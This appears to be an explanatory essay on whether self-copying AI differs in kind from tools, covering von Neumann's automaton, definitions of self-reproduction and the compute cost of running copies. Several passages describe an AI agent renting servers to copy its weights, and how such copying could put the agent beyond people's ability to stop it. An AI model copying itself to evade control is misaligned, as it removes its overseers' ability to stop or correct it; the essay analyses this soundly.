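# Do AI systems that can copy themselves differ in kind from tools that cannot reproduce or repair themselves?

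## The claim, its premises and what "a difference in kind" means

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence is one more tool, like the tractor or the car, or something that needs its own analysis. One argument for the second view is based on reproduction. A tractor cannot build another tractor, pass on what it has learned or repair itself, whereas an AI system can run as thousands of identical copies that can all receive the same improvement. It may also one day operate the mines, factories and power stations that supply its hardware.

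### A tractor, a car and an AI model

A factory builds tractors one by one, and the thousandth takes nearly as much steel, rubber and work as the tenth. A tractor does not improve with use. A farmer who finds a better way to plough a wet field may tell the neighbours, but no tractor changes, and a better engine reaches a farm only when somebody buys it. People also have to maintain and fuel tractors. A farmer in Iowa PBS's *Tractors Come to the Farms* remembers early ones that broke down, would not start in summer heat or winter cold, and burned gasoline that he had to buy. Horses ate feed grown on the farm, bred, and healed from cuts. American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, so the tractor displaced a working population that could reproduce and repair itself.

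The metal parts of a car are much the same, but a modern car also carries software. The manufacturer can fix a fault in the braking software of a million connected cars overnight by sending them all one update, while a mechanic still has to replace each worn brake pad by hand. The driver of a self-driving car is also software, which the manufacturer can copy into a second car in minutes, though building that car requires a factory.

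With an AI model, the software is nearly the whole product. The models behind chatbots are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic arranged in layers. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, compares the layers to the floors of a tall building. Numbers representing the input, such as the pixels of a dog photo, enter at the bottom. Each floor transforms them and passes the result up, and the top floor gives the output, such as the dog's breed. Each floor's transformation depends on other numbers, called weights, and a large model has billions of them.

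Training sets the weights, which start out random. At each step, a computer gives the network a stretch of text with the last word missing, compares the network's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word more likely. After many steps, the developer stops training and saves the weights as a file. The model is that file and a comparatively short program for doing the arithmetic, considered apart from any computer that runs them.

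To run a model, an operator loads its weights onto chips. A chip is a small piece of silicon with billions of electronic switches, and AI chips perform enormous numbers of multiplications at the same time. A data centre is a building full of these chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. A running copy is one instance of the model operating on such hardware. Hinton (2023) pointed out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that digital computers can run many copies of exactly the same model on different machines.

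If a data centre burns down, the copies of an AI model running there stop, but the model survives if someone has kept its file elsewhere. *Mortal Computation* (2023) calls such software immortal, because anyone can move it to other hardware and run it, and contrasts it with systems whose knowledge dies with the machine, as an animal's dies with its body. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, also uses the word "immortal" in his abstract for the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

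A tractor's blueprint is also information, and it is as easy to copy as an AI model's weights. But producing a working tractor from the blueprint takes a factory and months, whereas the weights need only some idle chips to run.

### The argument in five premises

Different writers defend different parts of the argument, and few defend all of it. In full it runs like this:

1. Another copy of a working AI costs little.
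2. What one copy learns can reach all the others.
3. AI systems can come to maintain and extend the hardware they run on.
4. Their number can therefore grow with their own output.
5. Analyses that rest on the behaviour of ordinary tools therefore fail for AI systems.

Premises 1 and 2 describe current software, but both need some qualification. "Little" in premise 1 refers only to copying the file, not to the chips and electricity that each running copy uses. The "can" in premise 2 depends on a good deal of human work. A chatbot does not usually change its weights during a conversation, so people have to collect the data, retrain the model and release the result.

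Premise 3 is mostly a forecast. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls its end point "self-sufficient AI", meaning a population of AI systems, along with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain it, that could go on making more copies of itself if every human suddenly died. She writes that present systems clearly lack the necessary abilities. Estimates of how soon they might acquire them differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra considered it "more likely than not" within ten years, while Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

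On a weak reading, premise 4 is already true, and it is true of tractors too. A tractor helps grow wheat, and the farmer uses some of the money from selling the wheat to buy a second tractor. Economists call such an input accumulable, meaning that people can increase its stock by investing output. An AI company that spends its revenue on more chips is doing the same thing. On the strong reading, AI systems and their machines make more of themselves without any human involvement, and this is true if and only if premise 3 is true.

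Much of the economic argument depends on an intermediate reading. The farmer who keeps buying tractors runs out of drivers, who can't be manufactured, so each further tractor adds less than the last. A running copy of a capable enough AI could be the driver as well as part of the machinery. In that case the driver shortage might ease long before any robot can build a chip factory unaided, although how far it eases depends on how much of the work still needs human labor.

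Premise 5 is the conclusion, and its weakest part is the word "fail". Any analysis of tractors gives wrong answers about AI if someone puts the wrong prices into it, but a better estimate would fix that. The claim is supposed to be that the analysis fails even with the right prices.

### Three tests for a difference in kind

For premise 5, a difference in kind is one that changes which equation or rule applies, not only the numbers that go into it. Doubling a tractor's horsepower, for example, changes only a number. There are at least three ways to tell whether the equation or rule itself has changed, and they do not always give the same result.

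One is to look at the form of growth. A dairy that fills 1,000 pots of yogurt a day adds the same amount every day, so after t days the total is a sum:

$$N(t) = N_0 + ct$$

where N₀ is the starting stock and c the daily output. The bacteria in the yogurt multiply instead. If they double in a time T, their number is

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

and each increase makes the next one larger. For a productive system, T is the replication time, the time it needs to make a second system equal to itself. Dercuano's *Gardening machines* works the yogurt case through to its absurd end. At four hours per doubling, 325 doublings take less than two months, and by then the bacteria would fill the observable universe. The essay goes on to ask where the milk would come from. Compounding describes a process only for as long as its inputs hold out, and the same caution applies to machines that need copper,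 power and land.

Compounding can also be slow. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 robots and adds 1,000 a year, while a separate population of 1,000 robots doubles every thirty years by copying itself. After thirty years the factory has 31,000 robots and the self-reproducing population has 2,000. The self-reproducing population overtakes the factory's only after almost 240 years, so someone planning for the next decade would be right to worry about the factory.

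Another test is whether an assumption of the standard analysis has become false. A bakery's accounts rely on the baker having one loaf fewer after selling one. They would not work for recipes, because a baker who sells a recipe still has it, and adjusting the price of flour would not fix the problem. In the case of AI, Byrnes (2025) argues in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* that the words "labor" and "capital" carry unstated assumptions that a sufficiently general AI would break.

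This test is too easy to pass. *Reshaping the Landscape*, Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode's study of how the tractor spread across American farms, found a false assumption in earlier work on the subject. Economists had taken the prices of horses and feed as given, when the spread of tractors was itself changing those prices. The remedy was a larger set of equations in which farm size and tractor adoption could influence each other. Nobody concluded that the tractor was different in kind. The test should therefore count only an assumption that the analysis cannot drop without becoming a different analysis. A plausible candidate is the assumption that the supply of workers grows only as fast as children grow up, however high wages rise.

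The remaining test is whether there is a threshold. Suppose a cold is spreading through a very large school. If each sick child infects 0.5 others on average, an outbreak that starts with 100 children ends at about 200 cases. At 0.7 it ends at about 330, and at 0.9 at about 1,000. At 1.1 the outbreak grows until it runs short of children who can still catch the cold. The step from 0.9 to 1.1 is the same size as the step from 0.5 to 0.7, and the virus may be almost identical, but only the step to 1.1 crosses the threshold of 1. A difference in degree can therefore produce a difference in kind if it crosses a threshold.

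For machines, the relevant measure is closure, the share of its own parts and upkeep that a productive system can supply without outside help. A workshop that makes all its own parts except one bearing still depends on an outside supplier. By definition, AI becomes self-sufficient only when it reaches full closure. It is less clear whether anyone would notice when that happened, since Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which a few people still do odd jobs around the system and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

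Two familiar cases show that the tests can give different answers. A spreadsheet program copies as easily as any AI model, so it breaks the loaf-and-accounts assumption, but spreadsheets do not make more spreadsheets, and their number does not compound on its own. Easy copying (premise 1) therefore cannot separate AI from other software. Horses are the opposite case. Their numbers compound without a factory, yet they were replaced at work by motor vehicles, which need factories to build them and mechanics to repair them.

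### When a difference in degree is enough

An ordinary tool can put people out of work and change an economy without differing in kind from what it replaced. The tractor replaced the horse because it pulled harder and covered more acres in a day, which are differences of degree. The economists Richard Steckel and William J. White credit its spread with a lasting change in the economy and landscape of the United States. The number of people working on farms fell from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, while the population rose from 92 million to almost 310 million, so the share working on farms fell from about one person in seven to one in fifty. Horses and mules all but vanished from the fields.

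The same holds for safety. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems with no more than human-like ability could still be a danger, because they could come to outnumber people and command more resources. His argument depends on how many AI systems there are, so it applies whether robots or human employees built the chips. Someone could reject premise 3, hold that AI differs only in degree from earlier software, and still have good reason to worry about a very large number of running copies.

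Whether AI differs in kind from past machines determines whether an economist can reliably estimate how much it will matter by adjusting the figures for those machines, or has to start from other assumptions. It does not determine how much AI will matter.

### Who holds which view

Among those who assert a difference, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts it most starkly. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he rejects the idea that AI is just a machine, and so something people master, and calls it "a real and mysterious creature". Hinton bases his case on copying and shared learning. Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, on Cold Takes, makes a related argument that detailed simulations of human beings would have most of their consequences because, like other software, they could run in many copies and at different speeds. The economist Jakub Growiec criticises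 his colleagues for assuming that AI will always be a tool in people's hands, and he would replace the division between labour and capital with one between physical work and information processing.

The best-known doubters are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a tool that people can and should control. It counts even electricity and the internet as normal in this sense. More recently, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that AI is transformative but that human and organisational change will set the pace. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) accepts that engines replaced horses almost completely, but argues that AI will not do the same to people, because it is a much less exact substitute for a person than an engine was for a horse.

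The disagreement is roughly between professions. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), by a self-described sceptic of explosive growth, reports that almost all economists expect AI to add less than 3% a year to economic growth, while AI insiders expect much more, possibly as much as 30%. Discussion has done little to narrow the disagreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The median answer was 25% among the experts and 5% among the superforecasters. The two groups then read each other's reasoning and were rewarded for predicting the other side's answers. Afterwards, the experts' median was still 25%, and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%.

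## Being copied and reproducing oneself

### Kant's watch and Butler's clover

The contrast between machines, which somebody has to build, and living things, which reproduce, is much older than computers. Immanuel Kant illustrated it with a watch in *Critique of Judgement* (1790). One wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it, and a watch does not make other watches from the material around it. A watch also does not replace a lost part or repair itself when it goes wrong, so a watchmaker has to do all of this work.

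Kant compared a watch with a tree. A tree produces other trees, and it grows by converting what it absorbs into its own kind of material. Its parts also keep one another alive, since the tree makes the leaves and dies if it keeps losing them. Kant concluded that a machine has only "moving power", while an organism also has "formative power". He wrote that the parts of an artificial instrument can never produce one another.

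Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains a reply to people who held much the same view of steam engines. Its narrator translates a treatise whose author fears machines and argues that they have a reproductive system. Machines make other machines only because people set them to it, but the author points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, so people could be part of the machines'. The author also considers the objection that a machine for making thimbles does not make thimble-making machines, and replies that a butterfly does not lay butterflies and most ants never breed. In the treatise, a steam engine is less like one animal than like a city, and each of its parts has its own specialised "breeders" in some workshop.

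The treatise is satire, but it is right that something can reproduce even if it needs another species to do so. But the bee does far less for the clover than people do for a steam engine. It carries pollen from one flower to another, which a gardener with a paintbrush could also do. The clover does the rest, and its seed contains both the genes for the next plant and a tiny living plant that can use them. A steam engine contributes nothing to making another engine, since people keep the drawings, read them, cast the metal and fit the parts together.

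So it matters what a helper supplies. Copying requires the code (the description of the thing to be made), the work of starting and carrying out the copying, and the machinery that does this work.

People may mean any of three things when they say that something "copies itself". A page on a photocopier is only being copied, because a person starts the process and the page had no part in making the machine. A computer virus starts its own copying, but on computers that people built, and this is called "self-copying" here. Only the bacterium reproduces itself, because it makes another bacterium, including all the machinery that the new one needs to make a third.

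### Von Neumann's automaton

In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could reproduce itself, even in principle. He first gave a reason to expect that it could not. If one machine can build another, it must contain a complete description of the other and the equipment to read that description and carry it out. The builder should therefore be more complicated than what it builds, and each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet animals have young as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated.

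Self-reproduction also seems to lead to a regress. Suppose a workshop has to build a second workshop from a drawing kept inside it. The drawing must show everything in the workshop, including itself, so it must contain a small picture of the drawing, which must contain a smaller picture, and so on without end, and nobody could finish it.

Von Neumann's solution uses about a dozen kinds of simple part, which float in large numbers in a reservoir. From these he put together three devices:

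1. A constructor, A. Given the description of any machine, it collects parts from the reservoir and builds that machine.
2. A copier, B. Given any description, it makes a second one. It does not interpret the description, any more than a device that duplicates punched tape has to know what the holes mean.
3. A controller, C. It runs the constructor first and the copier afterwards, puts the copied description into the newly built machine, and releases it.

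Call the three together D, and write $d_X$ for the description of a machine X. Then the devices do the following:

$$(A, d_X) \to X \qquad (B, d_X) \to d_X \qquad (D, d_X) \to (X, d_X)$$

Since X can be any machine, it can be D itself:

$$(D, d_D) \to (D, d_D)$$

The two sides are now the same. A machine that carries its own description has produced another machine with the same description, and the new machine can repeat the process.

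The regress never starts, because $d_D$ describes only D, not itself. In the workshop, the drawing shows a builder, a photocopier, a foreman and an empty drawer. The builder follows the drawing to make a second workshop with an empty drawer. The foreman then photocopies the drawing and puts the copy in the new drawer. No one needs a drawing of the drawing, because a photocopier can duplicate a sheet without instructions for drawing it.

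The machine thus uses the description twice, as instructions to follow and as an object to copy. Both uses are necessary. A workshop that only followed the drawing would build a second workshop without a drawing, which could not build a third. Copying the drawing without following it would produce only more drawings. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the original model stored two sets of instructions, one for building and one for copying, but logically one set is enough for both.

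A small constructor can build something larger than itself because the extra complexity comes from the description, which is longer for a larger machine. Living cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and copy it for the next cell. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) points out that von Neumann separated these two uses before anyone had discovered the structure of DNA.

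On paper, then, one watch could make other watches. The same trick works with pure text. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, and there is a version in English:

Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes it out again in full. The quoted phrase plays the same role as von Neumann's description. But the person following the instruction has to supply the hand and pen, just as a computer supplies everything a quine needs to run.

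Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, show how closely the quine and the automaton correspond. They also say that material self-replication is irrelevant to language models because these are purely symbolic machines with no physical architecture. That is reasonable for the file of weights, and for their own subject of how a program could improve itself. But it is wrong for a running copy, which occupies chips and uses electricity. Premise 3 of the argument concerns whether AI systems can ever supply their own chips.

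### A definition that relies on tampering

It can be hard to tell whether something is reproducing itself or only being copied. Imagine two lines of toy robots, all with red bodies and each carrying a card with the word "red" on it. In one line, each robot paints its child the colour named on its card. In the other, each robot paints its child the colour of its own body. Both lines stay red for ever, so an observer who only watches cannot tell which is which. But if someone paints one robot blue and leaves its card alone, its child will be red in the card-reading line and blue in the other.

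Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, proves a formal version of this. No criterion that uses only the undisturbed history can distinguish a machine that its parent built from a description from one that its parent copied directly. The paper therefore defines self-reproduction partly by what happens when someone interferes. (Its declaration on the use of AI credits the model Claude Opus 5.5 with proposing and writing the definition, at Doubrovinski's request.)

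The setting is a cellular automaton, an endless grid of squares, each in one of a few states. All the squares change together, step by step, and a fixed rule determines each square's next state from its neighbours and usually from its own present state. Von Neumann also worked out his machine in such a grid, with 29 possible states for each square. In Doubrovinski's definition, a pattern on the grid reproduces itself if it meets four conditions:

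1. It proliferates. For any number one cares to name, there will at some time be that many separate copies, and the surroundings alone do not account for them.
2. It divides into a code and a machine. Most random changes to the code reappear in the offspring, and most random changes to the machine do not.
3. The code determines the machine, so that a fairly short decoding procedure can work out the one from the other.
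4. If someone erases the machine, the code stops multiplying.

Von Neumann's workshop shows why the second condition is the right one. An error in the drawing is repeated in every later workshop, but a dent in the builder's arm is not passed on, because the next builder's arm is made from the drawing.

The definition has to exclude what Doubrovinski calls the "infection" automaton. Its squares are either white or black, and a white square turns black if any neighbour is black. A single black square becomes a block of nine, then of twenty-five. This is no more interesting than red dye spreading through water, which Cotler and colleagues give as an example of superficial copying, even if one could say that each black square reproduces by infecting its neighbours. The automaton fails the condition on proliferation because it only makes one blob bigger and never produces a separate second object.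 If it started with two blobs, they would merge.

A harder case is a rule under which a square becomes black if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are black. This rule copies every pattern. Any picture up to seven squares across turns into four separate, perfect copies after 8 steps and sixteen after 72. A drawing of a face, however detailed, would multiply as well as anything could. But it fails the fourth condition, because the grid's rule does the copying. Whichever part of the face someone calls the machine, they can erase it and the rest will multiply just as fast.

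A computer's copy command is like this rule. It duplicates a model's weights, a cake recipe or a holiday photograph in the same way, and only the file's length makes a difference. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about scanners and operating systems.

No one has yet shown that Doubrovinski's definition includes von Neumann's automaton, the machine that inspired it. Doubrovinski conjectures that some complete version of the automaton meets all four conditions, but a proof would need a design that specifies every square and an argument that later generations never collide with earlier ones.

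The four conditions also admit some objects that do very little. Suppose the rule of a grid copies any code that lies next to a certain "catalyst" square, and puts a new catalyst beside each copy. A code with one catalyst square could then satisfy all four conditions, although the rule does nearly all the copying. Doubrovinski therefore adds a measure of how much the object contributes, defined as the complexity of the simplest machinery that could replace its own. For the catalyst, that machinery is a single square. The measure is also low for a pattern that reproduces only because it contains a "key" that triggers the rule. Such a pattern contributes only the key, even though reproduction looks like a rare achievement because very few patterns contain it.

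### Eight hard cases

The table applies these distinctions to some cases outside the grid.

| Case | Source of the code | What does the copying | Source of the machinery | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopied page | The page | A person with a photocopier | The photocopier's manufacturer | Being copied |
| Computer virus | The virus | The virus's instructions, on an infected computer | Computer manufacturers | Self-copying |
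| Biological virus | The virus's genes | An infected cell, following those genes | Mostly the infected cell | Close to self-copying |
| Mule | A horse and a donkey | Its cells divide, but it has no young | The mule's own cells | Self-reproduction of cells only |
| Tractor | The manufacturer's drawings | A factory | The factory | Manufacture by others |
| Tractor factory | Drawings of tractors | The factory makes tractors, and builders make factories | Construction and machine-tool firms | Making something else |
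| A model's weights | The file | An operator with a copy command | Chip makers and data-centre owners | Being copied |
| AI agent that rents a server | The weights, if the agent can reach them | The agent's commands, on rented computers | Chip makers and the server's owner | Self-copying |

A biological virus comes closer to self-reproduction than a computer virus does. Its genes encode its shell, and the infected cell builds new shells from them, so damage to one virus's shell does not pass to its offspring. But the cell's machinery does the copying, so for some viruses, including polio, the genetic material alone is enough to produce new viruses once it is inside a cell.

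Something can maintain itself well without being able to reproduce. Kant's watch can neither repair nor reproduce itself, but a mule grows and heals even though it is almost always sterile. A farmer who wanted another mule had to breed a mare with a donkey. Of the working animals that tractors displaced, only the horses could both heal and reproduce.

A tractor factory is like von Neumann's constructor when it has been given a description of something other than itself. Giving the factory its own drawings would not help much, because it cannot pour foundations or make machine tools. Butler's comparison with a city is more useful here than his example of clover. An industrial economy, including its mines, toolmakers and people, does make more tractor factories. It also makes more hammers, and nobody thinks this puts hammers in a special category. Once the boundary includes people, every tool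 belongs to a system that reproduces. The claim about AI is interesting only if someone can draw the boundary without people, and that depends on closure, meaning whether the system inside the boundary can make everything it needs to reproduce.

The last row needs explanation. An AI agent is a model connected to a program that lets it act, for instance by typing commands into a computer or spending money from an account. To copy itself, an agent would have to rent a server, send its weights there, and install and start the program that runs them. Researchers test agents on steps like these. If an agent managed all of them, would it be reproducing itself?

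Doubrovinski wrote the four conditions for patterns on a grid, but they are still a helpful guide. If someone retrained the agent slightly before it made copies, the copies would inherit the change. If the agent's own server developed a fault, a copy on another server would not inherit it. If someone switched the agent off before it copied itself, the weights would stay where they were. So far the agent looks like a self-reproducer, with the weights as its code and the server as its machine.

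It fails on the third condition because the new server is not derived from the agent's weights. A manufacturer built the server from its own drawings, very likely before the model existed, and it would run any other program equally well. The small program that lets the agent act doesn't count as the agent's machine. The agent copies that program along with the weights, including any errors in it, so by the second condition the program is code too. The agent therefore sends only code to the new server, which is machinery that already exists.

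An AI system that can copy itself but can't build servers can multiply rapidly only until it fills the servers it can get. Suppose an agent and its copies doubled in number every hour, each needed its own server, and they could get a million servers. They would fill them all in about 20 hours. After that, their number could rise only as fast as people built more servers or better software fitted more copies onto each one. A system that also built its own servers could keep multiplying until it ran short of materials, energy or room.

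The difference between being copied and reproducing oneself also affects who can stop the process. A page or a file of weights stops being copied when people stop copying it. To stop a self-copying program, people have to find the copies or deny them computers. That may be difficult, but people still control the supply of new computers. If a system built its own machinery, people could no longer stop it by cutting off that supply.

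### Does anything reproduce unaided?

One objection to ranking these cases is that everything that reproduces depends on its surroundings, so an agent that finds servers should not rank below a rabbit that finds grass. Rabbits also need water and air, and von Neumann's automaton needs a reservoir full of parts. Zhang and colleagues say that a self-reproducing system has to make its copy "independent of any other things", but taken literally, this would mean that nothing has ever reproduced itself.

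Von Neumann had dealt with most of this in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966, after von Neumann's death. He accepted that no machine produces matter out of nothing, and that it makes no sense to judge a machine apart from its surroundings. He asked which parts the surroundings provide ready-made. If each part is as complex as a whole organism, there is no problem left to solve, and a device that only unpacked finished copies of itself would be a trivial case. If the parts are single atoms, the inquiry becomes a matter of chemistry. He settled on ten to fifteen kinds of part, including a simple switch modelled on a nerve cell, a "muscle", devices that make or cut connections, and sources of energy.

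The rabbit and the agent differ greatly by this standard. A meadow contains no rabbit hearts or eyes, so the rabbit has to make them out of grass. The agent's surroundings already contain complete servers connected to a power supply, so it doesn't have to build any hardware.

The reply does not produce a sharp line, though. Von Neumann admitted that there is no strict rule for choosing the parts, only common sense. There are many steps between renting a server and making one from sand and copper ore, such as assembling servers from bought chips or making chips with bought equipment. Not all animals make everything they need from raw materials either. Humans cannot make vitamin C and have to get it from food. If the size of the ready-made parts were all that mattered, self-copying and self-reproduction would differ only in degree.

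It is better to look for a threshold in what sustains the supply of ready-made parts than in their size or number. Rabbits depend on grass, which grows whether or not anyone wants to feed them, while a self-copying agent depends on servers that people have to keep making. If people stopped, the agent would have only the existing machines to run on until they wore out.

Von Neumann showed that a machine can be organised to build another like itself, but he assumed a practically unlimited supply of parts. He said that taking the parts for granted had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. His construction therefore does not show whether machines could turn ore into motors and chips without human help, which is a question about industry. Kant's tree does more than the automaton in this respect, because it makes its own material.

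Surroundings can also rule out reproduction even when they allow any amount of intelligence. Cotler and colleagues prove that a world where a machine can carry out every possible computation need not contain any machine that can reproduce itself. Their example is a single line of cells, which small moving "heads" read and write. One head by itself can compute anything an ordinary computer can. But each head marks the cells it has passed through, and any head that reaches a cell marked by another stops for good. No head can leave instructions where another could use them, so nothing in this world can set up a working copy of itself. A very capable AI model on a computer with no connection to any other would be in a similar position, unless it could persuade somebody to carry the file out.

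## What another running copy costs

Premise 1, that another copy of a working AI costs little, is true of the weights file. For a running copy, it depends on the price of memory, chips and electricity.

### Moving the weights

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares several ways of sending Kimi K2 from the machines that train it to the machines that run it. Going through a disk takes several minutes, and broadcasting over the network takes about 50 seconds. The fastest method, which sends pieces directly from one machine to another, takes about 1.2 seconds. Moonshot's own tool can update thousands of chips in about 20 seconds, according to the notes to *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026).

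All these times are for chips that somebody has already bought, installed and connected to a power supply.

### Memory, chips and power

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, the chips have to read the weights from memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) how long this takes on a rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6, a later version of Kimi K2. The weights are compressed to half a byte each, so the chips read 500 gigabytes for every token. At the hardware's theoretical top speed, this takes a little under a thousandth of a second.

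Reading the model's weights for just one conversation would be wasteful, because the same reading can serve hundreds. On Epoch AI's idealised figures, the rack needs about 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for one user, and only about 1.27 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of 800 users. Beyond about 870 users, each new one slows down all the others.

So eight hundred running copies can share one set of weights. But each copy needs its own working memory of the text it has read and written so far, which saves it from processing the whole text again for every new token. In Epoch AI's example, this memory takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. At that rate, a long coding session of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes, and 110 such sessions need as much memory as the weights.

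The chips also have to read this working memory for every new token, so long sessions run more slowly as well as taking up more memory. Epoch AI estimated that the 3.4 million NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025 could generate about 20 billion tokens a second in response to 8,000-token requests, but only 500 million a second in response to 128,000-token requests. The number of copies a chip can run therefore depends heavily on what the copies are doing.

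The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve at once without falling below a set speed, by replaying recorded agent sessions. NVIDIA reports that one GB300 chip served 57.5 agents at 30 tokens a second, while one of its older H200 chips served 1.4. The agents were running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that is relatively cheap to run. On the GB300, a megawatt was enough for 61,400 agents, or about 16 watts each, which is what a bright LED bulb uses. But Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that the benchmark counts only the power used by the AI chips and their memory, so cooling, networking and ordinary processors require additional power.

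The hardware is the larger expense. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic had a capital cost of $35 billion, for computing power equal to about 700,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or $50,000 per H100. If an H100 served as many agents as an H200, each agent's share would be about $36,000, roughly the price of a small tractor. The newest chips cost more, but they serve about forty times as many agents, so the share per agent has fallen substantially.

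### What the training computers could run

According to a well-known argument, extra copies of a model are cheap because training it takes so much computing power that the same computers could afterwards run an enormous number of copies.

Let N be the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes 2N operations. Training includes this step, and then has to work out how to adjust every weight, which takes about twice as many operations again. The total for training is therefore about 6N per token, or 6ND altogether. If the same number of operations went into running the model, it would process

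$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D \text{ tokens}$$

Training a model and running it both take compute in proportion to the model's size, so the ratio between the two depends only on the amount of training text.

Suppose D is 30 trillion tokens, so that 3D is 90 trillion. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* mentions 10 tokens a second as an old benchmark for a fast enough model, because it is about the speed at which people read. At that speed, one copy would need 9 trillion seconds to get through 90 trillion tokens, which is about 285,000 years. The training computation is thus equivalent to 285,000 copies running for a year. If the training took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster of chips that did it could run

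$$\frac{90 \times 10^{12}}{10 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 1.04 \text{ million copies}$$

at the same time.

Karnofsky made an earlier estimate of this kind in his essay for Cold Takes. He calculated that the amount of computation used to train a human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year each. He adapted figures from a report by Cotra for a system arriving around 2036, which would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.

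This is about a thousand times the result above because, at ten tokens a second, Karnofsky's figures correspond to a model trained on 33 quadrillion tokens instead of 30 trillion. His method was sound, but he assumed a training run about 2,000 times larger than the largest that Epoch AI lists, which is for xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

### Correcting the sum

The calculation assumes that chips work as fast when running a model as when training it, but in practice they are slower. In training, all the text is available from the start, so the chips can process many tokens in parallel. A running copy has to finish one token before it can begin the next, which leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle. In a 2025 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that chips running models achieve 5% to 30% of their maximum speed. If a cluster reached 40% of its maximum speed in training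 and 10% in running, it could run 250,000 copies instead of a million.

Memory is a separate limit. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, but the chips still have to store all trillion.

The 90 trillion tokens must also cover what the copies read. In Epoch AI's example of a typical coding request, the agent reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents mostly reread what they have already seen. Keeping the old text in working memory saves arithmetic but uses more memory.

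A million copies of a current model may do less work than a million people, because models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. An eight-hour workday of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. A copy that writes ten tokens a second around the clock produces 864,000 a day. A million copies would therefore do about as much work as 100,000 to 1.1 million people, and only on tasks that the model is able to do.

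Reinforcement learning raises the estimate. In this stage of training, the model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model in the benchmark above, describes training a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then combining the experts into one. The 6ND formula leaves out most of this work, so it underestimates how many copies the computers that trained a recent model could run. A developer also has chips besides those used for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and the other half for serving customers.

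With so many corrections, it is safer to ignore training and count how many agents the chips can serve. Suppose the cluster has 100,000 GB300 chips. At 57.5 agents per chip, it could run 5.75 million copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that all the AI chips that the world's supply of specialised memory allows from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the most capable models, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million, based on the same research. An agent running one of those models therefore needs roughly 11 to 58 times as much hardware, so the cluster could run between 100,000 and 500,000 of them.

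The textbook million is therefore probably a few times too high for the best models and too low for cheap ones. Karnofsky imagined one developer running several hundred million copies on the computing power used to create one model, but with today's leading models, that many copies would need more than three years' worth of the world's AI memory.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

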